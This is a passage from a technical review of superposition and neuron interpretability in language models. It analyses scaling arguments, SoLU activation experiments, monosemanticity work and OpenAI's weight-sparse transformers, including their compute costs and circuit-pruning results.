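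It is also hard to establish that a neuron is dedicated to one feature. Gurnee's team could not rule out that a seemingly monosemantic neuron also responds to some very rare feature. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks that had enough dimensions to give every feature its own, but whose neurons still became polysemantic because random starting weights had assigned several features to the same neuron. Polysemantic neurons in a large model would therefore not show that the model had too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

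### Katta's argument from the shape of models

Katta (2024) approaches the question without any measurements in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, a short theoretical note. It starts from a finding by Kaplan and colleagues that loss depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on whether a model is deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Katta imagines two models with equal parameters, trained on the same data:

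| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | m | 2m |
| Layers | ℓ | ℓ/4 |
| Parameters, approximately | m²ℓ | m²ℓ |
| Width × layers | mℓ | mℓ/2 |
| Features per dimension, if both learn F features | F/(mℓ) | 2F/(mℓ) |

Since the models have the same loss, Katta assumes that they have learned the same features. Model B then has to hold twice as many features per dimension. More superposition requires rarer features, but a feature's rarity depends on the data, which are the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition within layers does not fully explain how networks represent features, or models with equal loss do not learn the same features.

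Katta's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The formula linking superposition to rarity comes from compressed sensing and gives the maximum number of features per dimension, but Katta treats it as the number a model actually has. If model A is below the maximum, model B can hold twice as many features per dimension as A without needing rarer features.

The table also assumes that each feature belongs to one layer. A residual stream can carry the same feature through many layers, and if it carried all F features throughout, model A would have F/m features per dimension and model B half as many. The assumption about loss may also be wrong, because under Liu and Gore's formula, doubling model A's width and quartering its depth would raise the reducible loss by a third if model A had the best shape for its compute.

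Katta's note compares two models of the same size, so it does not show that larger models have more superposition. But its way of counting suggests that if the number of learned features grew in proportion to the number of parameters, features per dimension would grow in proportion to the width m, because parameters grow as m²ℓ and available dimensions as mℓ. Katta considers a similar rule, in which features grow as the square of a layer's width, but thinks it would require a form of compression quite different from superposition.

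### How many features a layer can compute

Results on computation in superposition give nearly the same square relationship. The toy networks in the previous section only store features and read them back, and their critical width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. Shi and colleagues review a proof that the width must also grow nearly as the square of the number of features present at once if one fixed linear map reads them back. But a network also has to compute new features from old ones, which takes more room.

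A simple example is a feature that is present when two others, such as "Python code" and "comment", are both present. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, a single neuron can compute the new feature as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Computing one such feature for every pair of a thousand input features, with one neuron per pair, takes about half a million neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can compute whether each pair of features is present using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair then indicates whether that pair is present. Any one of these neurons may have fired because of some other pair, but if few features are present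 at a time, the average is nearly right. When the inputs are in superposition, a layer can compute all pairs of d features with about √d neurons, up to powers of log d. Networks with many layers also have to clean up accumulating errors, and the paper finds that such a network of width m can emulate a circuit about m^1.5 wide.

The neglected logarithmic factors are large. In the version with inputs on separate dimensions, the width grows as the eighth power of log d. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs this factor alone is about 25 billion. That is still less than the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own, but the results have little bearing on networks of practical size.

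Adler and Shavit prove lower and upper bounds on the number of neurons needed. Their network must be able to compute any list of F pairs, in any order, depending on its weights. There are F! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂ F! bits, which is roughly F log F. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least about √(F log F). They also construct a network that does the task exactly with about √F · log F neurons. Hänni's layer can be smaller because it always computes all the pairs, so its weights don't have to encode a choice.

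A layer of width m can thus compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind. The maximum number per neuron grows almost in proportion to width, or about fivefold between 100 million and 10 billion parameters in models shaped like Chinchilla. If large models come close to this limit, the premise of the growing-cost argument holds. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, Adler and Shavit's construction computes a million features with 20,000 neurons, or 50 features per neuron. For a hundred million features it needs about 266,000 neurons, or about 380 features per neuron.

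These savings are for inputs with at most two features present. For v features, Adler and Shavit give an additional factor of v × 2^v × log d, where d is again the number of input features. At v = 10, v × 2^v alone is more than 10,000, which would cancel the savings at both sizes. Better constructions may exist, but this one does not show that superposition saves neurons when many features are present at once.

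It is also unclear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount three studies of networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In the first, the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others. The second study found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of features in the training target and disappeared without it. The third study used a clean target and losses that language models are not trained on. With squared error, the network ignored half the features. It spread each feature over five to seven neurons only when the researchers raised the exponent of the loss, so that large errors counted for more.

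### The cost in weights and the cost in width

Superposition might save other resources besides neurons. In a network with one neuron per feature and one dimension per input, each neuron that computes a pair has two nonzero input weights. The table compares this network with Adler and Shavit's construction, again ignoring constants.

| | 1 million features | 100 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one per feature | 1 million | 100 million |
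| Neurons, with superposition | 20,000 | 266,000 |
| Nonzero weights, one neuron per feature | 2 million | 200 million |
| Weights, with superposition | 400 million | 71 billion |

The network without superposition has far more neurons but fewer nonzero weights. The construction with superposition may use more weights than necessary, so the lower bound, about 20 million bits for a million features, is a better guide. Without superposition, specifying which two of a million inputs each neuron reads takes 40 bits per neuron, or 40 million bits in all. Both networks therefore have to contain about the same amount of information, and these bounds don't require more nonzero weights when a design gives up superposition.

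The matrices do grow. With a million inputs and a million neurons, a weight matrix has a trillion entries, but only two million are nonzero. The superposed layer's matrix has 400 million entries. Hardware that multiplies whole matrices, including the zeros, would do 2,500 times as much work for the wider layer. The penalty for avoiding superposition would therefore depend on how well hardware can skip zeros.

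This favourable result requires that each feature depend on only a few others. At a million features, the superposed network has 20 weights per feature by the lower bound, or 400 by the construction. If recognizing German takes evidence from thousands of words, a dedicated neuron for it needs thousands of nonzero weights, and a network of such neurons would have more nonzero weights than the superposed one.

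The residual stream also has to be free of superposition. Otherwise, a neuron that depends on two features needs a nonzero weight for nearly every dimension of the stream. At a width of 20,000, a million dedicated neurons would need 20 billion nonzero weights, 50 times as many as the superposed layer has.

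## SoLU: an activation function tested up to 50 billion parameters

So far, the case for a growing cost has rested on toy networks and proofs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce superposition in real language models by changing the activation function in their feedforward layers. The models they trained ranged from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, a range that few designs for interpretability have covered. Later work, some of it also from Anthropic, has cast doubt on some of their results.

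### How SoLU favours single neurons

In a feedforward layer, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and an activation function turns the sum into the neuron's output. Many transformers use GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own sum. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer, and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

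SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of sums for the whole layer. The softmax gives neuron i the share exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), and the shares add up to 1. Because the exponential grows so quickly, a neuron with a large sum takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. The paper gives three examples with four neurons:

| Sums | Outputs, approximately |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
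| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the top row, the two large values push the small ones almost to zero. A feature that drives a single neuron, as in the middle row, passes through nearly unchanged, while a feature spread over all four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength. The difference remains when the inputs are equally long, since SoLU preserves 95% of the length of (4, 0, 0, 0) but only 25% of the length of (2, 2, 2, 2). A network therefore gets a strong signal through the layer most easily by concentrating each feature on one neuron. It can't do that for every feature if it has more features than neurons, so SoLU weakens many of those it stores in superposition.

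SoLU shrinks a vector spread evenly over n neurons by a factor of n. Because larger models have wider layers, SoLU may push harder against superposition in them than in small models. This complicates any comparison between sizes.

### The penalty for SoLU alone

In preliminary experiments, the neurons of SoLU models seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like dense ones 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. This is direct evidence that the penalty grows with model size, as the toy networks suggest. But Elhage and colleagues don't give the penalty at each size or list the models they tested, so we can't tell how quickly it rose.

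Even if the penalty rises in this way, the loss gap in nats could shrink. Suppose the penalty was 30% at 100 million parameters and 50% at 50 billion. In the formula from the first section, gap = R × (k^−0.34 − 1), the smaller model has a reducible loss R of 0.774 nats and a k of 0.7, and the larger has an R of 0.094 nats and a k of 0.5. The gap then shrinks from about 0.10 nats to 0.025. To keep it at 0.10 nats, the 50-billion-parameter model would have to perform like one 88% smaller. These figures extrapolate the Chinchilla law beyond the models used to fit it, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the exact constants.

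Measured by equivalent size, the cost in this example grows slowly. As the model becomes 500 times larger, k falls by a factor of 1.4. In the toy networks with α = 1.2 and practically unlimited features, k would fall by a factor of about 140 over the same range. One reason to expect a milder effect from SoLU is that it discourages superposition without forbidding it, and does so only in the feedforward layers.

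Some of the penalty may be unrelated to superposition. Very small outputs can make a network harder to train, and SoLU's outputs get smaller as layers get wider. This could explain part of the 30–50% penalty and part of its growth with model size. Elhage and colleagues looked for a fix with this kind of problem in mind, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed.

### No measurable penalty with LayerNorm

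Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed the penalty. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, so every list comes out at the same scale.

Elhage and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and LayerNorm and one with the usual activation function. The models ranged from one layer to 64, and each size had roughly four times as many parameters as the one before. At every size, the SoLU model's equivalent size was between 0.95 and 1.05 times its actual size, and at 50 billion parameters it was 1.01 times. The larger SoLU models did slightly better relative to the baseline, but they think this is more likely than not noise. By the Chinchilla constants, a 1% change in model size at 50 billion parameters corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.0003 nats.

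The comparison may be slightly unfair to SoLU, because the team used training settings chosen for the baseline. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. On seven sets of test questions, the two designs performed about equally well overall. SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. If SoLU made models lose rare features, we would expect worse recall, but one test out of seven is weak evidence of that.

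### How many neurons a person can explain

Three members of the team rated neurons to find out whether SoLU had made them easier to understand. At each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 text snippets, with highlights showing where the neuron was active. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The neurons came in random order, and the raters didn't know which model each one belonged to.

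| Models | Neurons rated per design | Interpretable, baseline | Interpretable, SoLU | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers, pooled | 240 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 points | 4.4 points |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 9 points | 8.8 points |

The standard errors are calculated here from the sample sizes, treating the neurons as independent random draws. Up to 40 layers, or about 12 billion parameters, the gain is far too large to be chance. At 64 layers the gain is 16 points smaller, which is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, √(4.4² + 8.8²) = 9.8 points. If SoLU worked equally well at every size, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

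A stronger hint is that the raw share of interpretable neurons in SoLU models fell from 60% to 42%, or 2.5 standard errors, so these models probably did become harder to explain. For an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point fall in the gain, the team would have needed to rate about 350 neurons from each of the two 64-layer models, which would take 12 to 23 hours at one or two minutes per neuron. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum post about the paper, also calls for a repeat with a larger sample.

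Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gain. Neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in a minute or two, and the 64-layer model's neurons did seem more sophisticated to the team. Alternatively, something about very deep models, or the way they train, may weaken SoLU's effect.

If SoLU's neurons remained monosemantic at 50 billion parameters and only became harder to recognize, then SoLU worked as well as it did at smaller sizes, with no greater loss of performance. If SoLU had partly stopped working, its good performance at that size is only weak evidence about how much capability a model loses by avoiding superposition. The baseline's score stayed at about a third, which is evidence against the first explanation, because harder concepts should have lowered that score too. With only 60 neurons per model, though, a fall of several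 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

Work at OpenAI gives some support to the idea of harder concepts. Researchers there had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. Like the SoLU result, this shows that the activation function matters.

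Part of the gain came from the additional LayerNorm. A 16-layer model with that LayerNorm but the usual activation function had a share of interpretable neurons about halfway between the baseline's and the SoLU model's.

### How LayerNorm lets superposition back in

LayerNorm restores the scale that SoLU takes away. For example, take a strong feature on one neuron, with sums (4, 0, 0, 0), and a weak one spread over two, with sums (1, 1, 0, 0):

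| Sums | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

After SoLU, the vector for the spread-out feature is about one-seventh as long as the other. LayerNorm then rescales the two vectors to the same length, so the rest of the network receives the spread-out feature at full strength.

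The same thing follows from the formula. The softmax divides every neuron's output by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all neurons share. This means that

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The softmax's denominator, through which the neurons compete, changes the activations that researchers inspect but not what the model computes. The exponential does affect the computation, because inputs of 4 and 1 produce outputs that differ by a factor of 80. A strong feature on a single neuron therefore makes weaker ones small by comparison. When no such feature is present, LayerNorm scales up the remaining activations.

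Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Some align with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread across many neurons and produce only small activations until LayerNorm amplifies them.

To check this, one member of the team examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He took about a thousand text examples, some chosen by the neuron's activation before LayerNorm and some by its activation after it, and sorted them by whether they fitted this interpretation. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm. He studied only one neuron this way, and he knew which set each example came from. But the team had the same impression from looking at a variety of other neurons, and the result is what one would expect if LayerNorm were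 letting hidden features through.

This undermines the claim that SoLU reduces superposition without losing capability. SoLU alone carried a penalty of 30–50%, which went away when the network could use superposition again. The equivalent size of about 1 therefore describes a design that still has superposition, and nobody measured how much. Elhage and colleagues consider the recovery the first real, though circumstantial, evidence that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. They also warn that the remaining features may be harder to study than those of an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and wrongly believe they had found them all.

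### Larger models split their features

Elhage and colleagues saw several cases of the neuron splitting that Gurnee's team later used to explain some of the Pythia results. In larger SoLU models, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers split into neurons for individual characters, such as a "3" within a hexadecimal number. A neuron for words that look English but are German in context split into neurons for particular words, such as the German "die". Early layers of the larger models had different neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

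If this is typical, adding neurons doesn't bring a model much closer to having one for every feature, because the number of useful features grows too. Elhage and colleagues describe many early neurons as fitting the pattern "token X in language Y". If 10,000 tokens each occurred in 20 languages, there would be 200,000 such features. But most would be rare, and a model that ignored the rarest would lose little. Splitting therefore explains why superposition could persist as models grow, but it doesn't show whether avoiding superposition would reduce capability more in larger models.

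The examples came from informal exploration, and the team did not count how often neurons split.

### Doubts about the ratings and the approach

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. The raters saw only text that strongly activated a neuron, so their judgements show at most whether the neuron is monosemantic when it responds strongly. The team had hoped this would also indicate whether the neuron was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for designs that push strong activations towards a single meaning.

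SoLU moves unrelated features into weak activations, and the raters saw activations before LayerNorm, where those features are hardest to notice. The roughly 60% of SoLU neurons rated interpretable may therefore overstate how many have only one meaning, and the smaller gain at 64 layers may not reflect any change in superposition. All three raters gave SoLU about 60%, but one was less willing to ignore small activations and judged about 20% of the baseline's neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the others. A stricter standard could make the gain look larger, but the team hesitated to conclude much from one person's ratings.

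By 2023, researchers at Anthropic had given up on designs of this kind. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports several attempts to prevent superposition by keeping most neurons inactive, in the extreme case all but one. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why using a network with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Four equally likely features, A to D, never occur together, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though there is no superposition.

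Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't make language models fully monosemantic, because the models are trained on cross-entropy loss. With squared error, a monosemantic network may do equally well. The argument shows that a model could give up all the capability that superposition provides and still have neurons that nobody can explain. But the example has four features and fewer than four neurons. With one neuron for each feature, the loss would fall to zero. The conclusion therefore depends on features continuing to outnumber neurons, as does the case that avoiding superposition reduces capability more in larger models.

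In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a different test to look for a cost that doesn't appear in a model's own loss. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. They used SoLU and GeLU models with three and four layers, the larger ones with 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, joining a SoLU model's early layers to a GeLU model's later layers gave a higher loss than the reverse. This suggests that the GeLU models' internal representations contain more information useful for prediction.

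As a control, Brown and colleagues also joined each model to itself. The SoLU models were easier to join than the GeLU models, so a general difficulty in connecting SoLU layers doesn't explain the result. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. Any missing information need not lower the SoLU model's own performance, though, because its later layers have learned to work without it. They also say that the result may not carry over to much larger models.

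SoLU has since been used mainly as a research tool. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for example, tests an automatic method for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model because its neurons are easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls SoLU transformers uncommon and notes that the method fails on more complex neurons in later layers. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) builds sparse coding into the model, but the model is only the size of GPT-2.

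### Whether interpretability can be free

The SoLU paper also started a debate about whether a model could become more interpretable without losing performance. *Interpretability isn't free*, a LessWrong post, argues that this is impossible if the model's size and architecture stay the same. If superposition exists, the model represents more concepts than it has neurons because doing so improves its performance, so giving every neuron one meaning must lose something. Adding neurons wouldn't solve the problem, in the author's view, because there is always a finer distinction that lowers the loss a little more. The author calls the argument simple and intuitive, and is not confident in its conclusions.

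A reader replied that interpretability might not reduce capability if it helped training escape a poor solution, or if clear interfaces helped parts of the model work together. Research has not settled the matter either. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, cites one study in which less monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

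The two sides are partly talking about different things. Some polysemanticity arises only because features don't line up with neurons, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees. Lining them up needn't remove any features, so it could reduce capability little or not at all. That may be how SoLU with LayerNorm made more neurons readable at the same loss. Removing superposition, however, forces the network to give up features or find more room for them. The post's argument applies to that case, but it shows only that there is a capability cost. That cost could still shrink as models grow if each finer distinction reduces loss by less than the one before.

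The writer Gwern, in a comment quoted in *Interpretability isn't free*, raised the more worrying possibility that methods like SoLU reward networks that look simple on the surface but do important computation where researchers don't look. The hidden features in SoLU models partly fit this description, although nothing suggests anything more elaborate than small activations that LayerNorm amplifies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that restricting one part of a network may leave the network's incentive for superposition intact, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for instance by setting most of its weights to zero.

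## Weight-sparse transformers: larger models at a fixed number of nonzero weights

SoLU changed only the feedforward layers, so the rest of the network could still store features in superposition. In their OpenAI paper on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues constrained almost the whole network by keeping most of its weights at zero. They report that when the number of nonzero weights is fixed, larger models are both more capable and easier to interpret. The paper doesn't compare them with dense models that also grow, so this result doesn't establish that the capability cost shrinks with size.

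### Keeping only the largest weights

A neuron that reads features in superposition needs a nonzero weight for nearly every dimension of the residual stream, so a tight limit on nonzero weights allows few such neurons.

Gao's team started from a transformer much like GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 wide. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. They did the same to the biases and to the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zeroed weight still received an update at the next step, and it became nonzero again if the update made it large enough.

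Training starts with all weights nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights then tightens steadily over the first half of the run, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

The model keeps one dense part, a table that adds a score for each possible next token given the current one, so the sparse weights don't need to memorize common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The team counts only 0.9 million nonzero weights in some models, so its counts evidently exclude the table.

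The models were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by OpenAI's language models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. The results therefore come from much narrower text than the SoLU models were trained on.

### Circuits a sixteenth of the size

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size on 20 tasks, each of which requires the model to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model closes a string with a single or double quote, depending on how the string began. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two.

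A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and single dimensions of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning removes a node by freezing it at its average activation over the training data. An optimizer selects which nodes to remove, balancing the number left against the loss on the task. It stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The interpretability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges left.

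The team applied this to a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. At every target task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. When the team removed only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in an early feedforward layer detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. Later, an attention head finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The neurons and channels that do this have only 41 edges in total, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task.

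Other circuits are harder to separate from the rest of the model. A simplified circuit for nested lists has seven nodes and four edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Components left out of the simplified version add another 1,217 edges. A small circuit can therefore be hard to find by reading the weights, so the edge count is a limited guide to how easily a whole model can be understood.

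### What stays fixed as the models grow

Gao and colleagues made their models larger by widening them while keeping the number of layers constant. The models on their frontier have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. The total number of weights ranges from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion in the grid they used to study activations. Allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed total lowered the loss but enlarged the circuits. Increasing the total while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and also made the circuits smaller.

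In this comparison, the larger models are also sparser. With 3.7 million nonzero weights, a 7.4-million-parameter model has half of its weights nonzero, while a 1.9-billion-parameter model has only 1 in 512. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, credits the improvement to models that were "bigger and sparser".

There are at least two other quantities one could hold fixed. At constant depth, the total number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, while the number of neurons grows in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the total, with these consequences:

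| Held fixed as the width doubles | Nonzero weights | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights per neuron | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | Same | Falls to a quarter | Halve | Lower loss, smaller circuits |
| Nonzero weights per neuron | Double | Halves | Same | None |
| Share of weights that are nonzero | Quadruple | Same | Double | None |

If the share of nonzero weights stays fixed as a model grows, both the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights increase. In the results above, a larger total lowers loss and shrinks circuits, while more nonzero weights lower loss and enlarge circuits. Loss should therefore fall, but circuits could become larger or smaller. The team's grid allows this comparison, since 0.9 of 29.7 million weights, 3.7 of 118.8 million and 14.8 of 475.1 million are all 1 in 32. The paper doesn't report how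 circuit size changes at that fixed share.

Two other measurements also improved as the total number of weights grew and the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed. Activations in the residual stream became more concentrated, with more values near zero and a few large ones. Circuits from larger models also tended to work better when their activations were replaced with just two values, on and off, though the results were noisy. An on-or-off feature is easier to explain because there is no varying strength to account for.

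At a fixed total number of weights, however, more nonzero weights generally made the on–off replacement work better, even though they made the circuits larger. How interpretability changes along the lower rows of the table may therefore depend on the measure used.

### More places to put each weight

Gao and colleagues explain the improvement by the freedom to choose where the nonzero weights sit. A network with K nonzero weights among N positions contains information in the values of those weights and also in their positions. The number of bits needed to specify the positions is approximately

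N × H(K/N), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For 10 million nonzero weights, this gives:

| Total weights | Share nonzero | Bits in the positions | Bits per nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 10 | 47 million | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 81 million | 8.1 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 114 million | 11.4 |

Going from 100 million to 1 billion total weights adds 34 million position bits without adding a nonzero weight. Doubling the nonzero weights to 20 million in the 100-million-parameter model would instead raise the position bits to 72 million and give training 10 million more values to set. These figures measure how many different networks are possible. They don't show that training finds better networks, but the lower losses suggest that it does.

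Enlarging the model brings diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in the total number of weights adds only a little over three bits per nonzero weight. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons can also leave each neuron with too few connections to represent a feature that depends on many others, as "text is in German" might.

A much larger sparse network could contain a small dense network, almost unchanged, with the same number of nonzero weights. If training can find the best sparse network of that size, its loss should therefore be about as low as the dense network's, or lower. Sparsity may improve capability per nonzero weight, even though it reduces capability per total weight.

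The network in the corner would have just as much superposition as the dense one it copies. So a limit on the number of nonzero weights doesn't rule out superposition. It only favors arrangements with less superposition when there is enough room for them.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The zeros alone could account for this, because graphics processors multiply matrices in large blocks and spend as much time on a zero as on any other number. A sparse model that performed like a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights would need 100 times the dense model's compute if 1 in 100 of its weights were nonzero, and 1,000 times if 1 in 1,000 were.

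In the team's tests, skipping the zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply whole blocks reach about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the other units together reach about 60 trillion. Multiplications by scattered weights generally have to run on the slower units, so even a program that skipped every zero would take about 16 times as long for each remaining multiplication.

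During training, sparse weights can speed up the forward pass and the step that sends gradients back through the layers, but not the computation of each weight's gradient. That computation multiplies two dense matrices and takes about a third of the compute in ordinary training, so sparse weights can reduce training compute by at most a factor of about three. Gao's team think it may be possible to approximate this step or do it less often, and they consider the software problems in general solvable.

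They are more pessimistic about hardware. A chip for scattered weights needs space for wiring that can send any weight to any place, so it can do less arithmetic than a dense-matrix chip of the same area. They therefore believe that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and so are unlikely to reach the capability of the best models. The argument implies a lasting gap in efficiency, but it doesn't imply that the gap widens as models grow.

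The sparse model's compute relative to that of a dense model with equal loss may grow or shrink with total size, depending on how well the hardware can skip zeros. Going from 100 million to 1 billion total weights, with 10 million nonzero in both cases, raises the number of bits needed to specify the nonzero positions 1.7-fold. A rough guess is that the size of the dense model with equal loss also rises 1.7-fold, though nobody has measured how closely capability follows the information in a network. On that guess, if the hardware processes every zero, the sparse model's compute rises tenfold and the ratio grows about sixfold. If the hardware skips zeros perfectly, the sparse model's compute stays the same and the ratio falls by 40%. Even if the guess is wrong, the ratio would grow on present hardware unless the size of the equivalent dense model rose as fast as the total number of weights.

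### Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability was a challenge, and they still call it one in the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version. The frontier explains part of the difficulty, since a more capable model eventually needs more nonzero weights, and these enlarge the circuits unless the total number of weights also grows.

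How fast the total number of weights has to grow is unknown. Circuits may stay readable as long as the number of nonzero weights per neuron stays constant. If so, at constant depth, the total would have to grow as the square of the nonzero count. Starting from 14.8 million nonzero weights among 1.9 billion, a model with 1 billion nonzero weights would need a total of about 8.7 trillion. Making the model eight times deeper would reduce this to about 1.1 trillion. Even in the deeper model, the number of zeros per nonzero weight would rise from about 130 to about 1,100, which would increase the computation wasted on ordinary hardware.

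Under this assumption, the cost of staying interpretable grows with size. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so that researchers can look for the same mechanisms in stronger models. They think they are unlikely to scale up drastically without better software for sparse training.

The paper's current models still have some superposition. Especially in the more complex tasks, concepts are often spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. The paper gives two possible explanations. A little superposition within small groups of nodes may always be advantageous, in which case some would remain at any size. Or the models may be too narrow, since their widths are in the thousands, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents.

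Testing the second explanation would take a lot of memory and compute. A GPT-2-style layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the width of the residual stream, so eight layers with a width of 1 million would have about 100 trillion weights. Nearly all of them could be zero, but current training methods would still have to store and update all of them.

### Whether the pruned circuits are real

The frontier is only as reliable as its measure of interpretability, and a small circuit is informative only if it does what the full model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the strictest standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node's activation can be replaced with any value it takes on other text without hurting performance. Freezing the node at its average is a weaker test, and they found causal scrubbing much harder to pass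 in early experiments.

Gao and colleagues do have evidence that the full model uses one of the circuits. The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment should produce a false one. Both changes made the unpruned model choose the wrong closing brackets. In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that dilution also misleads dense models of similar capability, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse models.

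Some pruned circuits are less faithful to the full model. In a replication with models trained on simple English stories, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, though the result on a third was mixed. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". No model would have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

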